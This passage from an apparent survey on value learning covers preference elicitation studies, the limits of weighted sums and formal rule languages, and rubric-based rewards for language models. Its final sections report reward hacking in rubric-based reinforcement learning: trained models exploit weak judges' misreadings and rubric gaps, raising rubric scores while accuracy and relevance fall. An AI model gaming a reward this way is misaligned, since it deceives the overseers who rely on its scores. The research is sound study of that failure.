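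Many earlier systems for learning moral preferences use a weighted sum of such features, but half of the participants described something that doesn't fit a weighted sum, such as a threshold. One of them considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. No single weight on dependents fits this view. With all else equal, the weight must be positive for the participant to favour a patient with one dependent over a patient with none, but zero for the participant to be indifferent between patients with one and two.

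Several participants counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, after hearing that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. For others, the importance of one feature depended on another. Two said that dependents matter only if they are young, or if the patient is young enough that the dependents are likely to be young too.

A designer could repair the weighted sum by adding features such as "has any dependents", but the thresholds differ from person to person, so the designer can't set them all in advance. A decision tree can represent thresholds and interactions, but it is poorly suited to participants who gave each patient a point for every feature in their favour. Each of the six features can favour one patient, the other or neither, so the tree would have to handle 729 combinations. Keswani and colleagues suspect that covering all moral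 situations would take an infeasibly large number of rules.

One participant's rule causes trouble for any language that gives each patient a single score. This person put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of no more than four years:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 13 | 1 |
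| Z | 16 | 0 |

X beats Y and Y beats Z, because the years are close and the winner has more dependents. But Z beats X, because they differ by six years, which isn't close. This sensible-sounding rule produces a cycle, which no score can represent. The participant might well change the rule after seeing the cycle, so it isn't obvious that a learner should reproduce it.

The interviews also show vocabulary gaps. One participant chose a patient with a dependent because, with ten more years of life, the patient might leave behind a young adult instead of a child. The profile didn't give the dependent's age, so the participant had imagined it. Four participants said they needed more information to decide.

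Twenty people making three choices each are too few to estimate how common these patterns are in the population. The two choices that everyone saw had also been difficult for earlier participants. People may also describe their reasoning inaccurately. Most said that assigning weights matched their method well, but when asked follow-up questions, they could give only relative weights.

### Why accuracy hides the misfit

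A weighted sum can predict choices well even when it can't state the reasoning behind them. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted models to the kidney choices of 55 people from two earlier studies, with a separate model for each person. They compared standard methods with a model that can apply a threshold or other transformation to each feature, and can let one feature change how the others count, before adding up the results. They also tested simulated people who followed rules that the interview participants had described. The table gives average accuracy on choices the models hadn't seen:

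| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Transformed features | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For the real participants, the richer language improved accuracy by at most one percentage point over the weighted sum. Yet the two models can describe the same person very differently. In the richer model of one participant, years of life mattered only when a patient had no dependents, and a first dependent mattered much more than a second. The weighted sum missed both patterns, but it was 76% accurate, compared with 78% for the richer model. A difference that small could be chance, so accuracy alone gives little reason to believe the richer description.

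A simple case shows how a weighted sum can do so well. Suppose someone always favours a patient with dependents over one without, and otherwise chooses whoever would gain more years. Patients have zero, one or two dependents equally often, whatever their years. The best weighted sum puts an overwhelming weight on dependents. It can err only when one patient has one dependent and the other has two, which happens in two pairs out of nine. On those pairs it is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but its overall accuracy is still 89%. If every patient had one or two dependents, the same model would be wrong a quarter of the time.

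Unstable answers make such errors even harder to spot. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to compare kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and repeated six comparisons in every session. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. If a model is right 90% of the time, its remaining errors may therefore come from inconsistent answers or from a missing threshold. Repeating the questions can help distinguish these causes, as with the parent's answers.

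A more expressive language doesn't remove this instability. One type of neural network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some participants also relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

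### What the questions leave out

A person's choice between two options in a single case also may not reveal their preference about the overall pattern. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that some preferences for equal shares cannot be detected from such choices, whatever language the learner uses.

Suppose a parent has one ticket for Saturday and one for Sunday to give to two children, Ana and Ben. The parent puts 90% of the weight on each child getting one ticket and 10% on Ana going, because she enjoys outings more. A survey asks who should go on Saturday. To give each child one ticket, the parent would choose Ana if Ben goes on Sunday, and Ben if Ana does. The question doesn't mention Sunday, so these two cases cancel out and the parent chooses Ana because of the slight preference for her. The parent gives the same answer when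 asked about Sunday. The learner therefore gives Ana both tickets, which scores 0.10 by the parent's weights, while one ticket each would score 0.95.

More answers of the same kind don't help. If the learner doesn't know how noisy the parent's answers are, any weight below 100% on equal shares fits the answers equally well. The proof assumes that the parent treats all the possibilities for the other day alike. A real parent would probably ask what is happening on Sunday, and a good survey would let them ask, or would ask about whole weekends.

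Forced choices also hide indecision. Flanigan and Si reanalysed the 20 kidney interviews and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them. The original analysis counted six participants as uncertain, so the number depends heavily on the criteria. In simulations, a learner needed considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision. But a learner must also learn when people are undecided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning language models on human judgments made them agree with people more and express indecision more often, but they still misjudged when indecision was appropriate.

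Surveys can estimate how often a language can't express the wishes people state. They can't count wishes nobody thought to state, and there is no good reason to assume those fit equally well. A parent who takes equal treatment of the children for granted may list automations for the lights and the heating but never mention it. Every wish on the list could then fit the language even though the most important one is missing. The format can also influence what people say. Mattioli and Paternò's participants saw example rules before they began, and the kidney profiles showed everyone the same six features.

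### Whether moral concepts can be codified

So far, each gap has had a specific repair, such as a timer or a threshold. Some philosophers argue that no number of repairs would be enough for moral concepts. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979) and later work, John McDowell holds that no set of rules captures what a virtuous person knows. The actions we call kind, for example, may have nothing in common that we could state in purely descriptive terms. On this view, someone who didn't share the concern behind the word couldn't work out how to apply it to new cases.

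Jonathan Dancy argues in *Moral Reasons* (1993) that the same fact can be a reason in one case and no reason in another. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but not if I discover that you stole it from the library. The parent's rule has exceptions too. Ben's trip to the dentist doesn't entitle Ana to an outing unless he gets an ice cream afterwards, and perhaps not even then if Ana had an ice cream yesterday.

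A single exception proves little about whether a descriptive language is enough, because a language with interactions between features can express it. For example, a short rule can describe the participant in the kidney study for whom years of life stopped mattering once a patient had dependents. Dancy's examples are good evidence against fixed weights on simple features, but they would show that no descriptive language is enough only if the exceptions also followed no pattern.

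In "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith deny that this is possible. People learn words such as "right" and "fair" from a finite number of cases, then apply them to new ones and mostly understand one another. The cases must therefore share some descriptive pattern, or learners would have nothing to pick up. A defender of McDowell could reply that the cases share fairness itself, which people learn to recognise. But people have to recognise it through what they see and hear, so they must still rely on descriptive facts somehow.

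The argument that a pattern exists is convincing, but it doesn't show that the pattern can be stated briefly in a given vocabulary. Nearly all ways of dividing cases into fair and unfair, like nearly all Boolean rules, have no short description. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that people couldn't learn most of these divisions either. A concept that someone has learned can be described more compactly by the cases they learned from and their way of generalising. For example, a thousand cases, each with 20 yes/no features and a verdict, take 21,000 bits.

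The way of generalising accounts for most of the description's length. Like the interpreter in the invariance theorem, it adds a fixed length, but that length could be enormous, because specifying how to generalise might require describing a good deal of human psychology. McDowell's outsider is like a learner with a poor vocabulary. The pattern exists, but the outsider has no short way to state it and would need far more examples to find it.

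Language models now apply words such as "cruel" and "fair" to new cases much as people do, which supports the claim that there is a pattern to learn. This doesn't show that a purely descriptive vocabulary is enough to capture the pattern, because the models learn from text full of moral words.

A designer may not need to settle the dispute. If each new exception to the parent's rule comes up less often than the last, a list of 20 exceptions might be wrong on only a few days a year, even if no finite list matches what the parent means by fair. That could be good enough for a system that sends reminders, but perhaps not for one that plans the children's year to maximise its score.

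## Studies of whether people notice that their preference cannot be expressed

Most of the repairs described so far begin when a person notices that the representation language lacks something. PRESCA's user has to name the missing concept, and GenEth's ethicist has to see that a case calls for a new duty. A parent who wants Ana and Ben treated alike could notice such a gap when asked what matters, when choosing from a fixed set of options, or when seeing the learned rule or how the system acts on it. Researchers have studied each of these situations, though often with decisions that don't involve machines.

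### Calling one's own values to mind

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school, a decision they had all made recently. The students wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then went through a prepared list of 28 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered, and marked which of these matched something they had written. On average, the 62 students who followed the instructions wrote down 7.4 objectives and ticked 13.6, of which 7.6 matched nothing they had written.

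Bond and colleagues repeated this with executive MBA students and with students who were choosing a summer internship:

| Decision | People | Objectives ticked | Already on their own list | Only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive business programme | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Many of the forgotten objectives were important. In the first study, 71% of students had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had missed their most important one. These students ranked their objectives right after seeing what they had forgotten, which might have made them favour the ones they had remembered. The executive students therefore ranked theirs a week later, and the figures were higher, at 79% and 35%.

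The internship students still missed about half of their objectives, even though they had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and a real decision to make. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the forgotten objectives 6.8 on average and the remembered ones 7.4.

People may tick things on a list just because they sound sensible. As a partial check, Bond and colleagues added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings. It scored only 2.9, so the students weren't rating everything highly. But this objective wasn't on the list they had ticked, so the check doesn't show how freely they ticked. The lists also split some concerns into closely related entries. The internship list had separate entries for a better résumé and for being more attractive to employers, and a student who wrote "good for my career" might have matched it to only one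 of them. But some students matched their objectives to the list very generously, which made their own lists look more complete than they were. The exact share of forgotten objectives is therefore uncertain, but neither careless ticking nor closely related entries easily explain why so many people missed one of their top five.

Keeney found the same thing in 1995 when he interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software for about an hour each, asked about topics they had barely covered, and sent them written summaries to correct. Together they named 39 objectives, but each executive named 14 on average, or 36%, and only one named more than half. Just one mentioned any objective concerning society, although Keeney used society as a prompt. The executives agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted. Some of the differences may reflect their jobs, since a finance specialist has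 less reason to bring up product standards.

These studies didn't test whether forgetting an objective leads to a worse decision, as Bond and colleagues acknowledge. A person who forgets to list "near my family" may still turn down a distant school when the offer arrives, but a system that learned only from the list would not be able to take distance from family into account.

### Prompts that help and prompts that don't

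Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, investigated why people miss some of their own objectives. They asked students to list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them what they had missed, and asked why. Of 78 usable explanations, 49% described thinking too narrowly and 36% not thinking hard enough.

Bond and colleagues also reanalysed the 2008 data by dividing each list into four groups of similar objectives. Business-school students had remembered an average of 2.60 objectives in their best-remembered group, compared with 1.84 if forgetting were unrelated to group, and 0.58 in their worst-remembered group, compared with 1.36. They take this as strong evidence of narrow thinking, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because even random forgetting would leave more remembered objectives in some groups than in others. If a student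 ticked 14 objectives, in groups of 4, 4, 3 and 3, and had remembered 6 of them at random, the best-remembered group would contain 2.5 remembered objectives on average and the worst 0.6, very close to the observed averages.

Experiments that vary the prompt are more informative. In one, 158 MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a school on a blank page, under category headings such as "personal costs", or below four sample objectives. Students given headings wrote 12.7 entries on average, compared with 9.2 on the blank page, but both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed. The group given samples missed 10.8. Three of the four samples were about reputation or ranking, which may have kept students thinking along those lines. A system that starts by showing users a few example features or rules could have the same effect.

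A second attempt helps if people believe they need one. Another 295 students listed their objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests. Five of the six began with a warning that people usually miss more than half of their significant objectives at first:

| Request | Objectives added on average | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
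| Warning, add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |

The added objectives were about as important to the students as the original ones. With the warning, the headings made no reliable difference. However, these results are counts of entries, and the business-school experiment showed that a longer list can omit just as much.

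Ending a value learner's questions with "Anything else?" will therefore probably reveal little. The parent might list cost, safety and how much Ana enjoys swimming, then say that the list is complete. If asked directly whether the children's outings should match, the parent would probably say yes immediately. But whoever writes that question must already have thought of equal treatment, and could have put it in the vocabulary.

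Pooling many people's lists reduces this dependence on the designer. If one parent in 12 would mention equal treatment unprompted, there is a 65% chance that at least one parent in a group of 12 will mention it, and a 96% chance in a group of 36. Pooling helps least with a value that only one household holds.

### Answering within the options provided

A person can also have a value clearly in mind and still not report that a form has no place for it. Survey researchers have studied this by asking similar groups the same question with and without a list of answers. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes a 1979 experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One group chose from a card with five options, and the other answered in their own words.

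| Preference | Group with the card | Group without the card |
|---|---|---|
| Important work and a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3%, coded as "stimulating work" |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8%, coded as "opportunity for promotion" |
| Satisfaction, or liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

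Nearly 60% of the answers people gave in their own words were not among the five options on the card, but only 1% of the people with the card gave an answer that wasn't on it. So most people whose own answer would have been missing from the card chose something else without objecting. A researcher who saw only the card results would think the card covered almost everyone's answer.

Schuman and Presser then rewrote the options to match what people had said in their own words, but the new options still covered only 58% of the free answers. Some of the mismatch may not reflect lost preferences. A person who says "enjoyable work" and one who picks "a feeling of accomplishment" might mean much the same thing. Kalton and Schuman also report indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately than their own words do.

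In 1987 Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans about the country's most important problem and deliberately offered four problems that hardly anyone names unprompted. The question told people that they could name a different problem instead, but most still chose one of the four.

People seem to use an escape option when it requires no further thought. In two of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 30% of people gave an opinion on a proposed law that few, if any, could have known about. When the question offered "no opinion", this fell to 10% or less. In other experiments, offering a neutral middle answer raised the share who chose it by 10 to 49 percentage points. Naming a different national problem takes more effort, because people have to think of one while looking at four others.

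A learner that asks a parent whether Ana or Ben should go out on Saturday could therefore include the answer "it depends on something you haven't mentioned". The survey results suggest that parents would use this answer more often than a blank box labelled "other". The learner still wouldn't know what was missing, but it would get a clearer signal than from a forced choice.

### Judging how much a list leaves out

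Designers sometimes ask people whether a list is complete. An experiment on fault trees, diagrams that group the possible causes of a failure, suggests that people will overestimate how complete a list is. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw the same tree with three of the six branches removed.

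Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other". Those who saw a shortened tree should have put the causes from the missing branches there too, but they moved only a small part:

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" if people had adjusted fully | Their actual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
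| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because for the same missing branches, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other" and the students moved 16%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

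People may overlook causes missing from a fault tree because they fail to think of them. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tests this explanation against two others, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity means that people may file a missing cause under a branch that is still there, since a flat battery, for example, can look like a fault in the starting system. Credibility means that they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Both could happen with values. A parent might treat "family harmony" as covering equal treatment, or assume that the designers had a good reason to leave equal treatment out.

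Causes of car trouble are matters of fact, so the percentages don't apply directly to what people want. But the experiment is a reason to distrust people's approval of a feature list. If the parent is shown cost, weather, distance and "other", and says that "other" hardly matters, the list may still be missing Ben.

### Checking a rule for mistakes

The readability of a small language helps only if people can tell a right rule from a wrong one.

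In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true during given periods. A rule might require a robot to stay away from its opponents throughout a game and to reach a flag within 20 steps. They showed 62 people a map for a simple capture-the-flag game and a set of such rules. People had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could obey them. Each person judged 30 cases, with extra pay for correct answers.

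Participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have been right 33% of the time. But always answering "valid" would have done better than the average participant, at about 50%, because half the rule sets were valid.

People did lean towards "valid". They were usually right about valid rules and wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have found one winning plan and stopped looking. People also lean towards agreement in surveys. Schuman and Presser asked people whether they agreed with one of two opposite statements about the cause of crime. Of those shown the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions, 59.6% agreed, but of those shown the opposite statement, only 43.2% disagreed.

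The parent could make the same mistake when checking the rule "Ana must not go without Ben". The rule allows both to go or neither to go, and forbids sending Ana alone. A parent who checks those three cases will probably accept it. But the rule also allows Ben to go alone, and the parent has to think of that case to see the problem.

Siu and colleagues presented some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. People preferred the English but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols weren't the main difficulty. Those who knew more about formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, did somewhat better (rank correlation of 0.28). However, the 13 people who knew these methods well were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

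Before running their experiment, Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic makes systems easier for people to understand. None had tested this by having people other than the authors interpret the rules. Siu's task was demanding because the rules contained 17 to 49 symbols and participants had to consider every plan the rules allowed. The results show that a rule can be hard to check even when each part of it has a clear meaning. The parent's `a == b` is much shorter, though, so people might still judge it correctly.

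Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve accuracy by having people work through examples. Each of their 55 participants judged ten cases and could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Two of the three groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing path that obeyed them before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software also checked whether each path obeyed the rules.

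| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% |
| Paths required, no feedback | 66% |
| Paths required, with feedback | 67% |

The differences were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, but this doesn't show an improvement on the 2023 result, because random guessing between two possible answers gives 50%. The feedback group was also at a slight disadvantage, because they could give up and guess after three failed attempts at a path, and Hurley and colleagues counted every such guess as wrong.

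The exercise may also have reinforced the habit it was meant to correct. A person can easily find three winning paths for a bad rule that usually works, and after drawing them is allowed to call the rule valid. The parent could produce three good days under "Ana must not go without Ben" without thinking of Ben going alone. Requiring people to look for one bad outcome before accepting a rule would better address the mistake they tend to make.

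### Misreading one's own rule

Users who write the rule themselves can also miss a problem because they misunderstand the logic. Siu and colleagues summarise studies by Ben Greenman and colleagues, published in 2023, of students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic. Many misunderstood "finally" and "until", and they sometimes left out or wrongly added operators such as "globally", which means "at every moment from now on". They made many of these mistakes when translating English into logic, but tended to do well when translating logic into English.

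These errors would change the meaning of the parent's rule. In linear temporal logic, a formula with no time operator applies only to the first moment, so a parent who writes "Ana goes if and only if Ben goes" and leaves out "globally" has made a rule for the first day only. "Ben stays home until Ana is back" is also misleading, because in the logic it requires Ana to come back eventually but doesn't require Ben to go out once she has. In both cases the language can express what the parent wants, but the parent's formula doesn't, and the parent believes it does.

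A person in this position may misjudge why the system went wrong. If Ben stays home on the second day, the parent could conclude that the system can't handle equal treatment, when the rule is only missing one word. A parent whose system has no record of Ben could make the opposite mistake and keep rewording the rule, believing that some version will work.

### Showing behaviour instead of rules

People are better at objecting to a specific outcome than at imagining one. Participants who pushed the robot arm in the studies by Bobu and colleagues could see where the cup was going and react at once. The designer in Corapi and colleagues' file-sharing example spotted a bad revision because it produced unwanted violations at every step. In the objectives experiments, people recognised about twice as many objectives as they had listed.

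Research on temporal logic offers a rough comparison. Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether one particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, where people had to consider every possible plan. But unlike Siu's participants, Greenman's had training and only two answers to choose from. They still had more trouble recognising sequences that broke a formula than sequences that satisfied it. Judging one sequence at a time seems to make the task easier without removing the tendency to say that the formula is satisfied.

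The parent could avoid much of the logic by judging single days instead of reading rules. For example, the system could show a planned Saturday on which Ben goes to the zoo and Ana stays home, and ask whether that is all right.

This works only if the parent sees a case that the learned rule gets wrong. Suppose the rule is wrong only when Ben goes alone, which happens on one day in 20. If the system shows ten days at random, the chance that the parent sees such a day is 40%, and it takes 45 days to raise the chance to 90%. A system can do better by choosing days for which its candidate rules give different answers. If the candidates are "Ana must not go without Ben" and "both or neither", it should show a day when Ben goes alone. But when the system's language cannot express the right rule, the remaining candidates may all give the same wrong answer for the day that would reveal the problem.

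The display also has to include whatever the language leaves out. If the system shows the parent "Saturday: Ana, zoo, dry, £20", nothing in that line is wrong, and the fault-tree results suggest that many people wouldn't notice that Ben is missing. A parent standing in the hall on Saturday morning would see at once that Ben is still there. The people with the robot arm could likewise see the table, the laptop and their own bodies, whether or not the robot had a feature for them. Someone answering EARS's questions would see only the features it generated.

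Waiting for real behaviour means the bad outcome has to happen first. That is acceptable when the outcome is a missed trip to the zoo. For a system that makes large or irreversible decisions, it would be better to look for people's objections using a realistic simulation or a video that records more than the learner's features.

### From an objection to a diagnosis

An objection shows that the system got a case wrong, but not whether it needs more examples, misunderstood an earlier answer or cannot express the right rule in its representation language. A parent who corrects the same kind of mistake every weekend may reasonably think the system is learning slowly and keep correcting it.

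Users of program synthesizers have a similar problem when a search fails. In 2022, Dhanya Jayagopal, Justin Lubin and Sarah Chasins watched 22 novice programmers use existing synthesizers and described common misconceptions about what counts as progress and what makes a useful specification. In *Interpretable Program Synthesis* (2021), Tianyi Zhang and colleagues let 18 people see what a synthesizer had tried while it searched for regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The participants could then reason about why a search had failed and steer it, and they succeeded significantly more often than with a standard synthesizer.

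A value learner could borrow this idea. After several corrections, it could show the parent the best rules it had considered and a day on which each one fails. For example, "Ana goes" fails when Ben is left behind, and "Ben goes" fails when Ana is left behind. A parent who saw that every rule treated the children separately might realise that the system could not compare them. The parent would still have to read rules, which people do poorly, but each rule would come with an example of its mistake. Siu and colleagues similarly propose showing example behaviour alongside a specification, and asking people to choose the valid specification from several instead of approving a single candidate.

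Automatic checks would also help, because they don't depend on the parent suspecting a problem. A robot that assigns low probability to all its explanations, or a synthesizer that proves its grammar is too small, can alert the user that something is missing. The 2010 experiment suggests that such a warning would be worthwhile even when the system can't identify what is missing, since students who were told that their lists were probably incomplete added five times as many objectives as those who were only asked to review them.

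An experimenter could measure noticing directly by giving people a preference that the system's language can't express, letting them use the system, and recording whether and how soon they report the gap. Bobu and colleagues' user study included part of this design, and the participants' ratings showed that they noticed the side effects of a missing feature. But the researchers had told them what to correct, so participants didn't have to remember what mattered, and their ratings don't show whether they understood that the robot couldn't represent it. In the parent's case, the experimenter would tell people at the start that they want two children treated alike, give half of them a system with no record of the second child, Ben, and count how many ask where he is.

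## Written principles and rubrics in language-model training: whether natural language removes the limit

The parent in that experiment could use a short English sentence, "Treat Ana and Ben alike," to tell the system what it is missing. A current language model can apply that instruction to a weekend plan without anyone building a feature for it.

A system that takes its criteria in English isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary. English has a word or a paraphrase for almost everything people care about, and ways to state conditions, exceptions and comparisons. The parent can add that a trip to the dentist doesn't count unless there was ice cream afterwards, which would take several new predicates in inductive logic programming. The parent also needs no labelled days to write the rule down, whereas the learning-theory bound required 100 or more even in a well-chosen small language. The rule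 can be this short because the model has already learned how people use the word "alike", much as a short program relies on its interpreter. McDowell's argument about words such as "kind" is also somewhat weaker here, because a written criterion can use the word itself.

Developers already train language models on written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution as principles for every request and a rubric as criteria for a particular one. But training still requires turning the words into a number, which brings back some of the old limits.

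### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model read a reference answer to each question and write 7 to 20 criteria, each with a label: essential, important, optional or pitfall. A second model, the judge, then decides whether a new answer meets each criterion. The reward is

*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, a pitfall 0.9, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. The model in training writes 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

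Suppose the parent asks for a weekend plan and the model offers two:

| Criterion | Weight | Both children go to the park | Ana goes to the zoo alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both children get an outing, or neither does | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| The plan stays within budget | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| The plan gives opening times | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| The tone is friendly | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The plan that leaves Ben at home gets the higher reward because three lesser criteria together outweigh the essential one. The parent can fix this by giving the first criterion a weight of 2, which is more than the others combined. The plan that leaves Ben at home then gets 0.46, and the other plan gets 0.54. So this rubric had a badly chosen weight, but its language could express what the parent wants.

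Gunjal and colleagues compared training on rubrics with training on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10 for each answer. Rubrics led to relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Some of the larger gain may come from practice at satisfying rubrics, since HealthBench itself grades by rubric, but the gain on a multiple-choice test is harder to explain that way.

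Writing new criteria for each question worked better than using the same generic ones, such as "response is concise", for every question. This supports the argument for an open vocabulary. But the best results came from a version without the weighted sum, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. That judge can combine the criteria in ways that no set of weights could express. The drawback is that the rubric doesn't show how the judge combines them. Shan and Shao describe a similar trade-off between checklists, which are easy to add up but coarse, and written critiques, which are expressive but hard to turn into a score.

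### Judging one answer at a time

The weighted sum can handle "both or neither" only because the whole condition is a single criterion. Common advice on writing rubrics favors smaller criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric partly by its division into mutually independent units. A writer who took this literally might split the condition into "Ana gets an outing" and "Ben gets an outing", which would again give each child a separate weight. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) advises against splitting this far and recommends the smallest unit that is still meaningful, which for the parent is the whole sentence.

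A preference that spans two answers is harder to capture. Suppose a parent asks for help with Ana's birthday party in one conversation and with Ben's in another. The parent is happy with big or small parties, as long as both children get the same. The right score for Ben's plan then depends on Ana's plan, but the judge's input includes only Ben's. The additive-score proof therefore applies too, with answers in place of outings.

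The parent can write "Ben's party matches Ana's" in English, but this judge can't check it because it has nothing to compare Ben's party with. Writing 16 answers to each question doesn't help, because they are all plans for the same party. Writing "the party is small" instead would produce equal treatment, but it would also penalise two big parties, which the parent likes just as much as two small ones.

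A developer can fix this by showing the judge both plans together, or by putting a note about Ana's party into Ben's conversation. Either fix works like adding Saturday's outing to Sunday's state. The requirement that a model give two patients the same advice regardless of their names has the same form, so the problem matters well beyond birthdays.

### What nobody wrote and what the judge misread

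In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and science questions and distinguished two ways a rubric can fail.

To find misreadings, researchers gave the same answers and criteria to the judge used in training and to three stronger models. Of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, they measured the share, by weight, that all three stronger models judged unmet. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. In about a third of misreadings, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. For example, such a judge might mark "book tickets for Ana and Ben" as met when the plan books only Ana's.

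The three stronger models were used to find gaps in the rubrics. They compared answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

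The contents of the rubrics suggest an explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. Most of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and training improved only those:

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is present, such as a fact or a disclaimer | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
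| Something is absent, such as an error or irrelevant material | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

A rubric writer can list what a good answer should include, but can't easily list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. The explanation is plausible but untested, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't repeat the training with more weight on criteria that reward the absence of faults. The judges without a rubric were also language models, with their own biases. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the stronger judge kept improving until training ended, although HealthBench's criteria also mostly reward what an answer includes.

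English can easily express the missing criteria, such as "Nothing in the answer is false or beside the point." But to apply that one, the judge has to check every claim, whereas it can check for a particular disclaimer at a glance. A rubric for the parent's weekend could also have 20 lines about snacks, costs and opening times but none about leaving Ben out, for the same reason that students forgot roughly half of their own objectives.

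### When a rubric makes the judge worse

*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that first write a rubric for each question and then use it to choose the best answer. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the small model Qwen3-8B chose correctly 57.0% of the time without a rubric and 50.6% with one it had written. The accuracy of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hardly changed, from 68.3% to 68.7%. On the older RewardBench, rubrics lowered the accuracy of both models.

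A language model then sorted a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures, attributing 34.2% to missing criteria and 24.1% to criteria that were misaligned or too rigid. Yue and colleagues say the main cause is that the model writes the rubric before seeing any of the answers, so it can't determine which differences between them will matter.

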